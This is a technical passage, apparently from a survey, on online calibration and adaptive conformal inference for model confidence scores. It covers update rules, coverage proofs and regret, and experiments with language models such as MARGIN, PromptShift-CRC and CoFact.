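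This rate stood from 1998 until 2025, when Dagan and colleagues proved that a slightly lower exponent was possible but did not say how much lower. Their argument did not give an efficient algorithm, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) does. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson proved the first explicit exponent, about 0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. At a million rounds, this lowers the total error by about 5% if the constants are equal, so the improvement is of theoretical interest. The best known lower bound has an exponent of 0.54389, and the true rate lies between these two exponents.

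Smooth calibration is related to continuous calibration and also pools nearby scores. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, total smooth calibration error must grow at least as fast as the square root of T. Known methods achieve this rate, so it can't be improved.

### Calibration within overlapping groups

Scores that are calibrated overall can be miscalibrated for every kind of question. Suppose a help assistant assigns a confidence of 0.8 to equal numbers of billing and technical answers, and is right on 95% of the billing answers and 65% of the technical ones. Its overall accuracy on these answers is 80%, which matches the score, but the score is off by 0.15 for each group. Online multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within each of many groups at once, and the groups may overlap, as "billing questions" and "questions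 in Spanish" do.

In *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online $\ell_1$-Multicalibration*, Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025) achieve an average error of about $T^{-1/3}$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. At a million rounds, going from 10 groups to 10,000 raises their bound by only about 18%, but the computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups. A second algorithm avoids checking the groups one by one, but its error shrinks more slowly, at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, and it requires some restrictions on the questions and groups.

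*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* shows that the $T^{-1/3}$ rate is the best possible in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Three non-overlapping groups are enough to prove this if membership may depend on the score itself, for example "answers whose score is well above their true chance of being right". Dagan and colleagues beat that rate for plain calibration, so multicalibration is harder.

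This limit does not apply to a small, fixed set of groups that depend only on the question. The operator can run a separate calibrator for every combination of groups, and each calibrator then has the same rate as plain calibration. Five overlapping groups can produce up to 32 combinations, so each calibrator receives only a fraction of the verdicts.

These guarantees barely limit the error on rare topics. The standard error measure divides each group's total error by all T rounds, not by the number of rounds in the group. A topic that makes up 1% of questions can therefore add at most 0.01, even if every score on it is as wrong as possible. An overall multicalibration error of 0.01 does not rule out any level of error on that topic.

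## How does adaptive conformal inference move a threshold?

A prediction set depends on just one number, the conformal threshold, so the rule for updating it can be simpler than the rule for a calibrator, which has to correct a whole range of confidence scores. The standard rule is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*.

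Split conformal prediction uses the target error rate, alpha, to pick a threshold from past scores. ACI replaces alpha in that step with a working level, $\alpha_t$, and changes the level after each verdict:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. The target α stays fixed. Lowering the level raises the threshold, which makes the set larger.

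Suppose the target is 0.1, the step size is 0.01 and the level starts at 0.100. A miss would lower the level by 0.01 × 0.9, to 0.091, while a success would raise it by 0.01 × 0.1, to 0.101. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the level holds steady only if about one set in ten misses. With 100 past scores, a level of 0.100 puts the threshold at the 91st lowest score. Five straight misses lower the level to 0.055 and move the threshold to the 96th. After eleven straight misses, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every candidate.

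### Why the long-run error rate approaches the target

The proof makes no assumption about how the questions change or how good the model is. The first step is to show that a level that starts between 0 and 1 always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update moves the level by less than γ. When the level is below 0, the set contains every candidate, so it can't miss and the level rises. When the level is above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls.

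Now add up the updates from round 1 to round T. Every intermediate level cancels, which leaves

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Rearranging gives the gap between the actual error rate and the target:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

Because the final level lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the numerator is at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in size. Therefore

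$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With the numbers above, the bound is 0.91/(0.01T), or 91/T. That is 0.091 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0091 after 10,000.

The same algebra gives a tighter limit on excess misses, which usually matter more to an operator than a shortfall. The total number of misses can exceed the target by at most (0.1 + 0.01)/0.01 = 11, however long the stream runs, but it can fall short by as many as 91. After 1,000 rounds the target is 100 misses, so there will be between 9 and 111.

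One step of the proof can fail for language models. If an operator builds the set from a few sampled answers and all of them are wrong, even a set that includes every sample misses the correct answer. The level can then keep falling, and the bound no longer holds.

### What the guarantee means when verdicts are rare

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) moves the threshold only when a verdict arrives, so T in the bound counts verdicts rather than rounds. If 5% of 1,000 rounds get a verdict, ACI makes 50 updates.

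| Verdicts | Bound on the gap from a 10% target | Highest error rate the proof allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.82 (no information) | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 11.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0091 | 10.1% |

Guaranteeing an error rate within 0.01 of the target takes 9,100 verdicts, or 182,000 rounds if 5% of rounds get a verdict. The guarantee covers only the rounds with a verdict.

A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the sets less stable. At a step size of 0.05, the bound falls from 91/T to 19/T, but three misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to below 0, so the next set contains every candidate.

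A good starting level helps too. Gibbs and Candès argue that nobody can improve the bound by much without knowing one. They analyze a simplified version of ACI in which the correct level never changes and the total surplus of misses approaches the distance between the starting level and the correct one, divided by the step size. If the correct level is 0.05 and ACI starts at 0.10 with a step size of 0.01, it makes about five extra misses.

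In their main tests, Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 and a target of 90% coverage. When they predicted stock price volatility with the level fixed at 0.1, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell well below the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI stayed close to 90%. They also predicted vote totals in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 election, with the counties sorted by time zone. Coverage dropped at the changes of time zone with the fixed level but not with ACI.

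ACI's coverage swung much more widely on the stock data when Gibbs and Candès used raw errors as the score instead of errors relative to predicted volatility, because the scale of the raw errors kept changing.

### Moving the threshold directly

ACI changes a level, which then selects a threshold from past scores. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) skip the intermediate step and move the threshold q itself:

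$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

This method is called quantile tracking. With a threshold of 0.70, a step size η of 0.05 and a target error rate of 0.1, a miss raises the threshold to 0.745 and a success lowers it to 0.695. If the score is one minus the model's probability, the next set after a miss includes candidates with a probability of at least 0.255 instead of 0.30. For scores between 0 and 1, the same proof as for ACI shows that the error rate over T steps is within (1 + η)/(ηT) of the target, or 21/T in this example.

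The rule is gradient descent on the pinball loss, which penalizes a threshold more for being too low than for being too high. The loss is the distance between the threshold and the correct answer's score, multiplied by (1 − α) if the score is above the threshold and by α if it is below. At a target of α = 0.1, a threshold that is 0.1 too low has a loss of 0.09, and one that is 0.1 too high has a loss of 0.01. About 10% of the scores exceed the fixed threshold with the lowest total loss, as they should for a conformal threshold.

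ACI is quantile tracking applied to the rank of a score instead of its value. Ranks have the same scale for every model, so a step size of 0.005 means the same thing everywhere. The step size for quantile tracking has to match the scale of the scores, and Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to a tenth of the largest recent score. The advantage of quantile tracking is that a run of misses raises the threshold by fixed amounts, whereas in ACI it can make the threshold infinite. This matters most for numerical forecasts, where an infinite threshold means an infinitely wide interval. For a language model that chooses among fixed options, a threshold of 1 admits every option, and seven misses in a row are enough to reach it in the example above.

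### Running several step sizes in parallel

The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which an operator doesn't know in advance. In the 2021 analysis, it grows with the square root of the amount by which the correct level changes per round. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) avoids the choice with a method called DtACI, which runs eight copies of ACI at once, with step sizes doubling from 0.001 to 0.128. DtACI averages the eight levels, giving more weight to copies with a low recent pinball loss.

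Suppose the correct answer would have been in the set only at levels of 0.02 or lower. A copy at level 0.10 has a loss of 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072, and a copy at 0.03 has a loss of 0.009. With the paper's default settings, the method multiplies the first copy's weight by 0.82 and the second's by 0.98. It then redistributes a thousandth of the total weight equally among all copies, so that a copy that has done badly for months can regain weight quickly when conditions change.

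In simulations with sudden jumps, DtACI adjusted faster than an earlier method for combining step sizes, which gave old and recent losses similar importance. On stable data, DtACI did slightly worse because it never stops adjusting. Its long-run coverage exactly matches the target only if the weights gradually become less sensitive to recent losses. Gibbs and Candès advise against reducing this sensitivity when the speed of drift may change, and they found that the bias from not reducing it was small in practice.

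DtACI also requires more feedback than the basic rule, which uses only whether the set it showed contained the correct answer. DtACI needs the correct answer's score, because each copy would have produced a different set. A thumbs-down on a single answer doesn't provide that score.

### Conformal PID control

Quantile tracking reacts only after errors have happened, and by the same amount whether misses are close to the target or far above it. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani address both problems with ideas from PID control, a standard method for keeping machines at a set point, such as a furnace at a given temperature. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Their general rule is

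$$q_{t+1} = \hat q_{t+1} + r_t\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\text{err}_i - \alpha)\right).$$

The sum is the surplus of misses so far. In quantile tracking, the threshold is a starting value plus η times this surplus. The PID version passes the surplus through a function $r_t$ that is nearly flat around zero and very steep at the extremes. Small surpluses, which may be due to chance, barely move the threshold, while large ones raise it sharply. This keeps the long-run guarantee even if the scores have no upper limit.

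The other term, $\hat q_{t+1}$, is a forecast of the threshold needed in the next round. A separate model, called a scorecaster, makes this forecast from past data. For a help assistant, it might learn that answers are less reliable in the days after a software release. Bad forecasts don't break the long-run guarantee as long as they stay within a fixed range, but they can make the sets larger than necessary.

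In a test on COVID-19 deaths in California, the official four-week-ahead forecast intervals were meant to cover the actual number of deaths 80% of the time, but they missed it in eight of ten weeks during the winter of 2020–21. With PID control, the intervals missed in three of the ten. The scorecaster could use errors from all 50 states, many of which went through the winter wave at about the same time. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect gains this large only when the original forecasts leave out a predictable pattern.

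### Decaying steps, and the cost of tight control

A fixed step size keeps moving the threshold even when nothing has changed. In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) consider independent questions from a fixed distribution, with an unchanging score function. They show that, with a fixed step size, the threshold will infinitely often be so low that the prediction set is certain to miss the correct answer, and infinitely often so high that the set is certain to include it. This happens because chance eventually produces a long enough run of successes or misses, though such runs may be extremely rare when the steps are small.

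The steps can shrink over time, for example in proportion to $t^{-0.6}$. On a stable stream, the threshold then converges to the correct value. The guarantee for arbitrary streams remains but is weaker. With scores between 0 and 1 and steps of exactly $t^{-0.6}$, the error rate is within 0.126 of the target after 1,000 rounds and within 0.050 after 10,000. The corresponding bounds for fixed steps of 0.05 are 0.021 and 0.0021. Small steps also respond slowly to late drift, so the operator can reset them to a larger size after detecting a change. The long-run guarantee still holds if resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too fast.

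*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) explains why stability and a tight guarantee conflict. If an ideal system's sets each have exactly a 10% chance of missing, its number of misses after 10,000 rounds will typically differ from 1,000 by about 30, just by chance. ACI with a step size of 0.01 allows at most 11 misses above the target. To stay within that limit, it has to enlarge sets after bad luck and shrink them after good luck, even though the correct threshold has not moved.

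Suppose an operator requires the gap between the error rate and the target to shrink at least as fast as $T^{-\beta}$. Gui and colleagues prove that if β is at most 1/2, which matches the size of chance fluctuations, a method can meet the requirement on any stream and still do as well as split conformal prediction on a stable one, up to a constant factor. The conflict begins when β is above 1/2, because the requirement then makes the sets less accurate on a stable stream. ACI with a fixed step size has β = 1, the most demanding case. Gui and colleagues' method uses the split conformal threshold and overrides it only when the surplus or shortfall of misses is about to exceed the limit.

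Decaying steps don't achieve this optimum. At β = 1/2, their total coverage error on a stable stream grows like $T^{3/4}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ for the new method. Ignoring constants, the total error after 10,000 rounds is 1,000 with decaying steps and 100 with the new method.

### Good average coverage can hide useless sets

The main objection to ACI is that it guarantees coverage only on average over time. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives the extreme example of a system that ignores the data and includes every candidate in 90% of rounds and none in the other 10%. Its coverage is exactly 90%, but a help assistant that worked this way would list either every subscription plan or none.

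*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) first raised the concern that adaptive conformal inference (ACI) may get good coverage by correcting past mistakes instead of learning the right error level. With a step size of 0.01, 100 successes in a row on easy questions raise the level from 0.1 to 0.2. If hard questions follow, the prediction sets are too small, and the resulting misses offset the earlier successes. If the model is always right, the level keeps rising until the sets are small enough to miss.

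An operator who only wants to avoid excess misses can prevent this by capping the level at 0.1. The limit of 11 excess misses still holds, because the cap can only lower the level. However, the cap makes the sets larger during easy periods.

The guarantee on average coverage also doesn't extend to each topic or user. If billing makes up 10% of questions, a system could miss on every billing question and no others and still have 90% coverage. The guarantee could also hold if a customer asked five questions and got five misses.

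Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani point out that guaranteeing coverage in each round, with no assumptions about the data, would require infinitely large sets. Any guarantee more specific than an average needs assumptions. The 2021 paper on ACI shows that if the correct level never changes and past scores represent new ones perfectly, the average squared gap between the chance of a miss and the target is at most half the step size. Drift increases this gap. Under those assumptions, a step size of 0.01 keeps the typical gap to at most 0.07, which still allows a 17% chance of a miss in a typical round when the target is 10%.

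### Does low regret guarantee coverage?

Measuring regret can reveal when a system meets its target error rate by alternating between full and empty sets. Suppose the correct answer always scores 0.5 and the target error rate is 0.1. A fixed threshold of 0.5 has no pinball loss. A system that uses a threshold of 1 in 90% of rounds and 0 in the rest has an average loss of 0.09 per round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. DtACI has a regret guarantee over every stretch of a chosen length, such as 500 rounds, which limits how long it can perform badly after a change.

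But low regret does not guarantee coverage. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, give an example with a target of 50% coverage. The correct answer scores 0.5 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and the system uses thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. Each threshold is 0.1 too low, so the system's loss is 0.05 per round. The best fixed threshold has a loss of 0.125 per round, so the system has negative regret even though it never covers the correct answer.

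Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low regret implies coverage when the scores are independent draws from one reasonably smooth distribution and the threshold does not depend on the question. The proof fails if the distribution drifts. It also fails without drift if the threshold depends on the question, because the system can then set the threshold slightly too low for every type of question.

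In *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) identify the property that ACI has instead, gradient equilibrium, in which the average slope of the loss tends to zero. With a target miss rate of 10%, the slope of the pinball loss is 0.1 after a success and −0.9 after a miss, so the average slope is zero exactly when 10% of the sets miss. They show that neither gradient equilibrium nor vanishing regret implies the other. For example, a threshold that keeps jumping from far above the best value to far below it can have an average slope of zero and a high loss. An operator therefore needs a regret bound as well as ACI's coverage proof.

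A stricter form of regret gives both at once. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, use linearized regret,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\,(q_t - u),$$

where $g_t$ is the slope of the loss at the threshold used in round t and u is any fixed threshold. Ordinary regret is never larger than this sum, so a limit on the sum also limits regret. The sum contains u multiplied by the total of the slopes. If it stays small for every u, including very large and very small values, the total of the slopes must be small too, and so must the coverage error.

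This result lets designers obtain coverage guarantees directly for methods from online learning. Liu and colleagues use it to build a method with no step size, based on an algorithm for dividing money between two investments, one that pays off after a miss and one that pays off after a success. In their experiments on numerical predictions, the method gave smaller intervals than earlier methods for the same coverage. Removing the step size can weaken the guarantee. For an older method without a step size, their bound on the coverage error is about 0.055 after 10,000 rounds with scores between 0 and 1, compared with 0.0091 for ACI in the earlier example.

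### Coverage for each threshold and each topic

Another reply to the objection is to require the right coverage separately for each threshold the system uses. Alternating full and empty sets then fails, because the full sets always cover and the empty ones never do. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* presents MVP, a method that meets this standard on any stream, and also within groups of questions. Ramalingam and colleagues show that the standard is equivalent to low swap regret, again for reasonably smooth scores. Swap regret compares the system with the best replacement for each threshold it used, rather than a single replacement for all of them. It detects the problem that ordinary regret misses in the example with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9, because replacing those thresholds with 0.5 and 1 respectively would remove all the loss.

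The stricter standard slows adaptation. MVP chooses the threshold with the best historical coverage, and when Gibbs and Candès tested it on drifting data in 2022, it failed to follow the changes. The standard also divides the verdicts among thresholds. With a 90% target, even a perfect system's coverage over 100 rounds typically varies by 0.03, so an operator can't verify a threshold precisely after a few dozen uses.

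The simplest solution for topics is to run ACI separately on each one. A topic with 100 verdicts has its own limit of 11 excess misses, which allows an error rate of up to 21% at a 10% target. Ramalingam and colleagues offer a version for overlapping groups, which keeps one number per group and sets a question's threshold to the sum of the numbers for all the groups it belongs to. Suppose the numbers are 0.60 for all questions, 0.08 for billing and −0.03 for Spanish. The threshold for a billing question in Spanish is 0.65. With a step size of 0.05 and a target of 0.1, a miss on that question raises each of the three numbers by 0.045, so the threshold for the next such question is 0.785.

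In experiments, this method approached the target within groups faster than MVP. The proven limit on a group's coverage error is on the order of √T divided by the number of rounds in that group. For a topic with 100 of 10,000 questions, the limit is about 1 even before constants, which guarantees nothing. Ramalingam and colleagues suspect that the true limit is much lower, because the numbers stayed small in every experiment, but could not prove it.

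Operators willing to assume more about the data can aim for the right coverage in every round. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, assume that rounds are independent but allow their distribution to change gradually or suddenly. They add up the gaps between each round's chance of coverage and the target. Alternating full and empty sets gives a large average gap, 0.18 at a 90% target. Their method tests for drift and discards old calibration scores when it finds a change. They prove that, with a score function trained in advance, no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. Independence is a strong assumption for a chatbot, though, because a user who gets a wrong answer often asks the same question again.

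Coverage also counts all misses equally, although a wrong answer about a refund may do more harm than one about a menu setting. In *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026) therefore choose each round's level based on the estimated loss from the resulting decision, and use a separate correction to keep the long-run error rate at the target. On four forecasting problems, their method led to lower average losses than decisions based on ACI or DtACI. The operator must specify the loss for every combination of action and outcome in advance.

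## What happened when these updates were tried on language models?

Gupta and Ramdas tested online Platt scaling on data about bank customers, and Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive conformal inference (ACI) on stock prices and votes. Researchers have since tried both kinds of update on language models, mostly under favorable conditions, where either every answer got a verdict or the method needed no new verdicts.

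### A separate correction for each model

MARGIN (Armstrong, October 2026) is for systems that put the same question to several models and combine their answers. It learns a separate confidence correction for each model, because a stated confidence of 90% may be reliable from one model and badly inflated from another.

The method divides the confidence scale into three equal bands. For each model, it keeps two running averages in each band, one of how often the model's answers were right and one of its stated confidence. Both averages start at the middle of the band and use a step size of 0.04. The method corrects a new stated confidence by multiplying it by the first average divided by the second. If a model's answers in the top band have been right 60% of the time at an average stated confidence of 90%, the ratio is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, and a new stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.60.

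A single verdict has a modest effect. Suppose the first answer in the top band has a stated confidence of 0.9 and is wrong. The accuracy average falls from 0.833 to 0.800, and the confidence average rises from 0.833 to 0.836. The next stated confidence of 0.9 then becomes 0.86.

A ratio based on a handful of verdicts is unreliable, so MARGIN mixes it with the model's ratio across all three bands. This is called shrinkage. If the band has had n verdicts, the correction is

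$$\gamma = \frac{n}{n+100}\,\gamma_{\text{band}} + \frac{100}{n+100}\,\gamma_{\text{model}}.$$

With 25 verdicts, the band's own ratio gets a fifth of the weight and the model's overall ratio gets the rest. If the band's ratio is 0.50 and the overall ratio is 0.90, the correction is 0.82.

Armstrong tested the method on nine models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. Each model answered one set of questions and then another, and each calibrator kept what it had learned from the first set. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python problems, while BigCodeBench has harder ones that require many libraries. The switch from MMLU to MMLU-Pro went from science questions to harder business questions with more answer options. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition problems. In the last two rows of the table, the programs stayed the same but had to pass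 stricter tests.

The figures are expected calibration errors (ECE) after the switch, in percentage points.

| Switch | Raw confidence | MARGIN | Online Platt scaling | Fading bin averages | Bins over the last 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench | 66.8 | 13.0 | 15.3 | 28.1 | 41.1 |
| MBPP to BigCodeBench | 66.8 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 25.1 | 37.9 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | 18.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
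| GSM8K to MATH | 26.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| HumanEval, stricter tests | 8.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| MBPP, stricter tests | 18.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

All the online methods did much better than raw confidence. MARGIN clearly beat the others on the two switches to BigCodeBench. On MMLU-Pro, its difference from online Platt scaling was too small to be conclusive, and under stricter tests so were its differences from all the other online methods. The comparison used plain gradient descent for online Platt scaling, so it doesn't show how MARGIN would do against the Newton method that Gupta and Ramdas chose.

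The ECE figures also somewhat understate the calibration error. Armstrong pooled 100 random question orders before calculating each figure, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The average ECE of a single run would be at least as high.

### How fast the calibrator forgets

Armstrong did not isolate the reason for MARGIN's lead, but his other tests suggest that it mostly comes from discounting old verdicts quickly. Each model supplied only about 130 usable verdicts after the switch to BigCodeBench, so a calibrator that uses the last 200 was still using some HumanEval verdicts when the test ended. One such baseline, which computed the same kind of ratio as MARGIN but without bands, had an ECE of 41.4. MARGIN itself had an ECE of 47.1 when its step size was 0.005, which also gives it a memory of about 200 verdicts.

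The next table shows how the step size affected MARGIN's ECE. These runs processed the verdicts in a slightly different order, so the values at 0.04 differ a little from those above.

| Step size | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | MMLU to MMLU-Pro | GSM8K to MATH | HumanEval, stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 47.1 | 9.6 | 12.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.02 | 22.7 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.04 | 13.1 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
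| 0.08 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.32 | 16.3 | 7.4 | 14.7 | 8.7 |

The largest change in accuracy required a larger step size than the small changes did. The bands and the shrinkage mattered much less than the step size. On the first switch, using one band instead of three changed the ECE by 0.05 points. Removing shrinkage made no clear difference on four of the six switches and slightly improved results on the other two.

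MARGIN did worse when it had no history. In a test with 18 models that started directly on BigCodeBench, its ECE was 13.0. Four of five simple baselines did better, by 3.8 to 9.0 points, and the comparison with the fifth was inconclusive. The update rule may explain this, though Armstrong did not test it. MARGIN's accuracy average for the top band starts at 0.833, and that starting value still has a weight of 36% after 25 verdicts. If a model is right 15% of the time, MARGIN's estimate by then is about 0.40 on average, while a plain average of the same verdicts would be about 0.15. An operator could avoid much of this problem by using a plain average for the first few dozen verdicts and a running average after that.

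### Unequal steps for successes and failures

An operator who worries about overconfidence might want the calibrator to react more strongly to failures than to successes. Armstrong proves that this biases a running average even when nothing changes. Let θ be the true accuracy, s the step size after a right answer and f the step size after a wrong one. A right answer raises an estimate μ by s(1 − μ), and a wrong one lowers it by fμ. On average, the estimate stops moving when

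$$\theta s(1-\mu) = (1-\theta) f\mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu = \frac{\theta s}{\theta s + (1-\theta) f}.$$

The estimate settles at the true accuracy θ only if the two step sizes are the same. With a true accuracy of 80%, a success step of 0.02 and a failure step of 0.08, it settles around 0.50. The theorem assumes independent answers and a constant accuracy, but the bias also appeared in the experiments. With steps of 0.02 and 0.08, MARGIN's ECE on MBPP with stricter tests rose from 2.9 to 27.4.

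ACI also takes unequal steps, but they are necessary to hold the error rate at its target. A running average is meant to estimate accuracy, so its two step sizes must be equal.

### Better calibration can change which answer wins

A calibrator for one model usually keeps that model's answers in the same order of confidence. Calibrating several models separately can change the combined order of their answers, because one model's 0.9 may become 0.6 while another's 0.7 stays the same.

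On BigCodeBench, Armstrong looked at pairs of models in which exactly one had solved the problem. The more confident model was the right one in only 42% of cases, which is worse than chance. After MARGIN's corrections, it was right in 63%. When answers were chosen by a confidence-weighted vote, the share of problems solved rose from 13.9% to 27.9%.

Some of that gain came from how the system handled ties, since raw confidence left 78.5% of problems tied. With ties broken at random, the gain was 12.8 points instead of 14. On the easier HumanEval problems, any gain in the original vote was too small to be conclusive. The tests did not compare the vote with using the strongest model alone.

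### Does it help to weight similar questions more heavily?

ACI computes each threshold from a window of recent scores, all weighted equally. A help assistant might do better if the threshold for a billing question relied mainly on scores from earlier billing questions. Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested this idea in detail in *PromptShift-CRC* and found little benefit.

Their rule turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives more weight to past questions whose embeddings are similar to the new question's. If the new question is unlike most of the earlier ones, the rule shifts weight to the most recent questions. ACI then adjusts the error level after each verdict, as usual.

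The proof of ACI's long-run guarantee doesn't depend on how the threshold is computed from past scores, so the same bound holds for any weights, even poor ones. Since overall coverage is then not evidence of whether the weights help, Opoku and Banahene measured the miss rate just after each change in the questions, usually over 150 rounds. They also compared their rule with ordinary ACI using an equally short window of recent questions, because otherwise a benefit from using recent data could look like a benefit from using similar data.

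The target miss rate in these tests was 10%. The table gives the miss rate after changes on simulated data, on 2,565 MMLU questions answered by a small Qwen model, and on 4,000 prompts continued by GPT-2, an older model. In the GPT-2 test, a classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation, and a miss was a continuation that scored above the threshold.

| Method | Simulated data | MMLU | Toxicity |
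|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 80.2% | 9.7% | 14.4% |
| ACI with an equally short window | 8.8% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

On the simulated data, removing the ACI update from PromptShift-CRC raised its miss rate after changes from 9.0% to 21.4%. The similarity weights had a much smaller effect. On the toxicity data, PromptShift-CRC beat the short window by half a point, but ACI with a longer window did at least as well. When Opoku and Banahene compared PromptShift-CRC with versions of ACI whose thresholds were equally high on average, the miss rates differed by at most 0.55 percentage points in every setting. DtACI, which runs several step sizes at once and uses no similarity weights, did as well as PromptShift-CRC or better in most settings.

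The MMLU test was uninformative about the method because the right threshold hardly changed between subject areas, so even a fixed one worked. The median error score ranged from 0.10 to 0.55 across areas, but a 10% miss rate depends on the highest tenth of the scores, which began between 0.96 and 0.98 in every area. The threshold was also so high that the system would have abstained on at least 99.9% of the questions.

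Even when the right threshold did change, similar wording was a poor guide to risk. In the toxicity test, the weights were almost uniform, and for a prompt from the most toxic quarter, other prompts from that quarter got only 1.03 times the weight of the rest. Opoku and Banahene then made the weights up to four times more sensitive to distance and arranged the data so that earlier topics came back, but neither change helped consistently. A large distance between a new prompt and past ones did not reliably predict errors either. On the toxicity data, the most unfamiliar prompts led to fewer misses than the others.

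One practical advantage of PromptShift-CRC is that the operator doesn't need to find the best window length. The best of five windows was the shortest on the simulated data and the longest on the toxicity data, and PromptShift-CRC always did better than the worst. These experiments used small models and one way of computing embeddings, so a method that identifies difficult questions more directly might benefit more from weighting.

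### Adapting without any new verdicts

Weights matter more when no verdicts arrive after launch, because only they can then move the threshold. The usual approach weights each calibration question by the density ratio, which is how common that kind of question is now divided by how common it was in the calibration data.

The ten calibration scores used earlier to explain split conformal prediction gave a threshold of 0.70 at a target error rate of 20%. Suppose the questions with scores of 0.58, 0.70 and 0.92 were about billing, and billing has since grown from 30% to 60% of all questions. Each billing score now gets a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each of the other seven gets 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. A new billing question also gets a weight of 2, and the method treats its score as infinitely high. The weights add up to 12. Scores up to 0.70 make up 8/12, or 67%, which is less than the 80% required. Including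 0.92 raises the share to 10/12, or 83%, so the threshold rises to 0.92. The higher threshold makes the system more cautious, and calculating it requires no feedback on whether new answers were right.

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to long answers. It splits an answer into separate claims and removes those whose estimated reliability is below a threshold. The answer counts as an error if any false claim remains. For each calibration answer, CoFact finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim, and uses these thresholds as the calibration scores.

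The operator doesn't know the density ratios, so CoFact estimates them from the prompts and answers that arrive. It trains several simple models to tell current data from calibration data. The models restart at different intervals (1, 2, 4, 8 or more rounds), so some react quickly to changes and others average over longer periods. CoFact combines them according to their recent performance.

For one test, Hu and colleagues built a dataset called WildChat+ from records of real conversations with ChatGPT. They kept prompts answerable from Wikipedia and sampled 1,450 of them. The mix of topics changed over time, so they calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half. They aimed for 90% of answers to contain no false claims after filtering. Ordinary conformal filtering and a version designed to work within groups of questions both stayed below 90% for most of the test. CoFact also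 fell short for the first 50 rounds, but from about round 150 it was close to the target.

CoFact reaches the target by removing more claims. On MedLFQA, a set of medical questions, Hu and colleagues gradually shifted the mix toward questions with longer answers. Ordinary filtering kept 91% of the claims and left 81% of answers free of false ones, while CoFact kept 72% and left 90% of answers free of them. On short biographies, the share of answers without false claims rose only from 88.4% to 89.6%.

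The CoFact paper also compared its method with ACI, which received the true labels after each round, and found that ACI needed careful tuning. With a step size of 0.005 on the medical questions, ACI left 97.5% of answers free of false claims but kept only 21% of the claims. That result is hard to reconcile with the ACI rule, because an error rate of 2.5% over 2,000 rounds would have raised the working level from 0.10 to 0.85, and ACI should then have kept nearly all the claims. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that CoFact can match a method with labels.

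### The drift that reweighting cannot see

CoFact assumes that only the mix of prompts and answers can change, while the chance of a claim being true stays the same for any given prompt and answer. It therefore handles covariate drift but cannot detect regression-function drift.

Suppose a software company removes single sign-on from one of its plans. Customers ask the same question as before and the model gives the same answer, which is now wrong. Because the prompts and answers haven't changed, the weights and threshold stay the same. Only a verdict or an updated source of facts could reveal the change.

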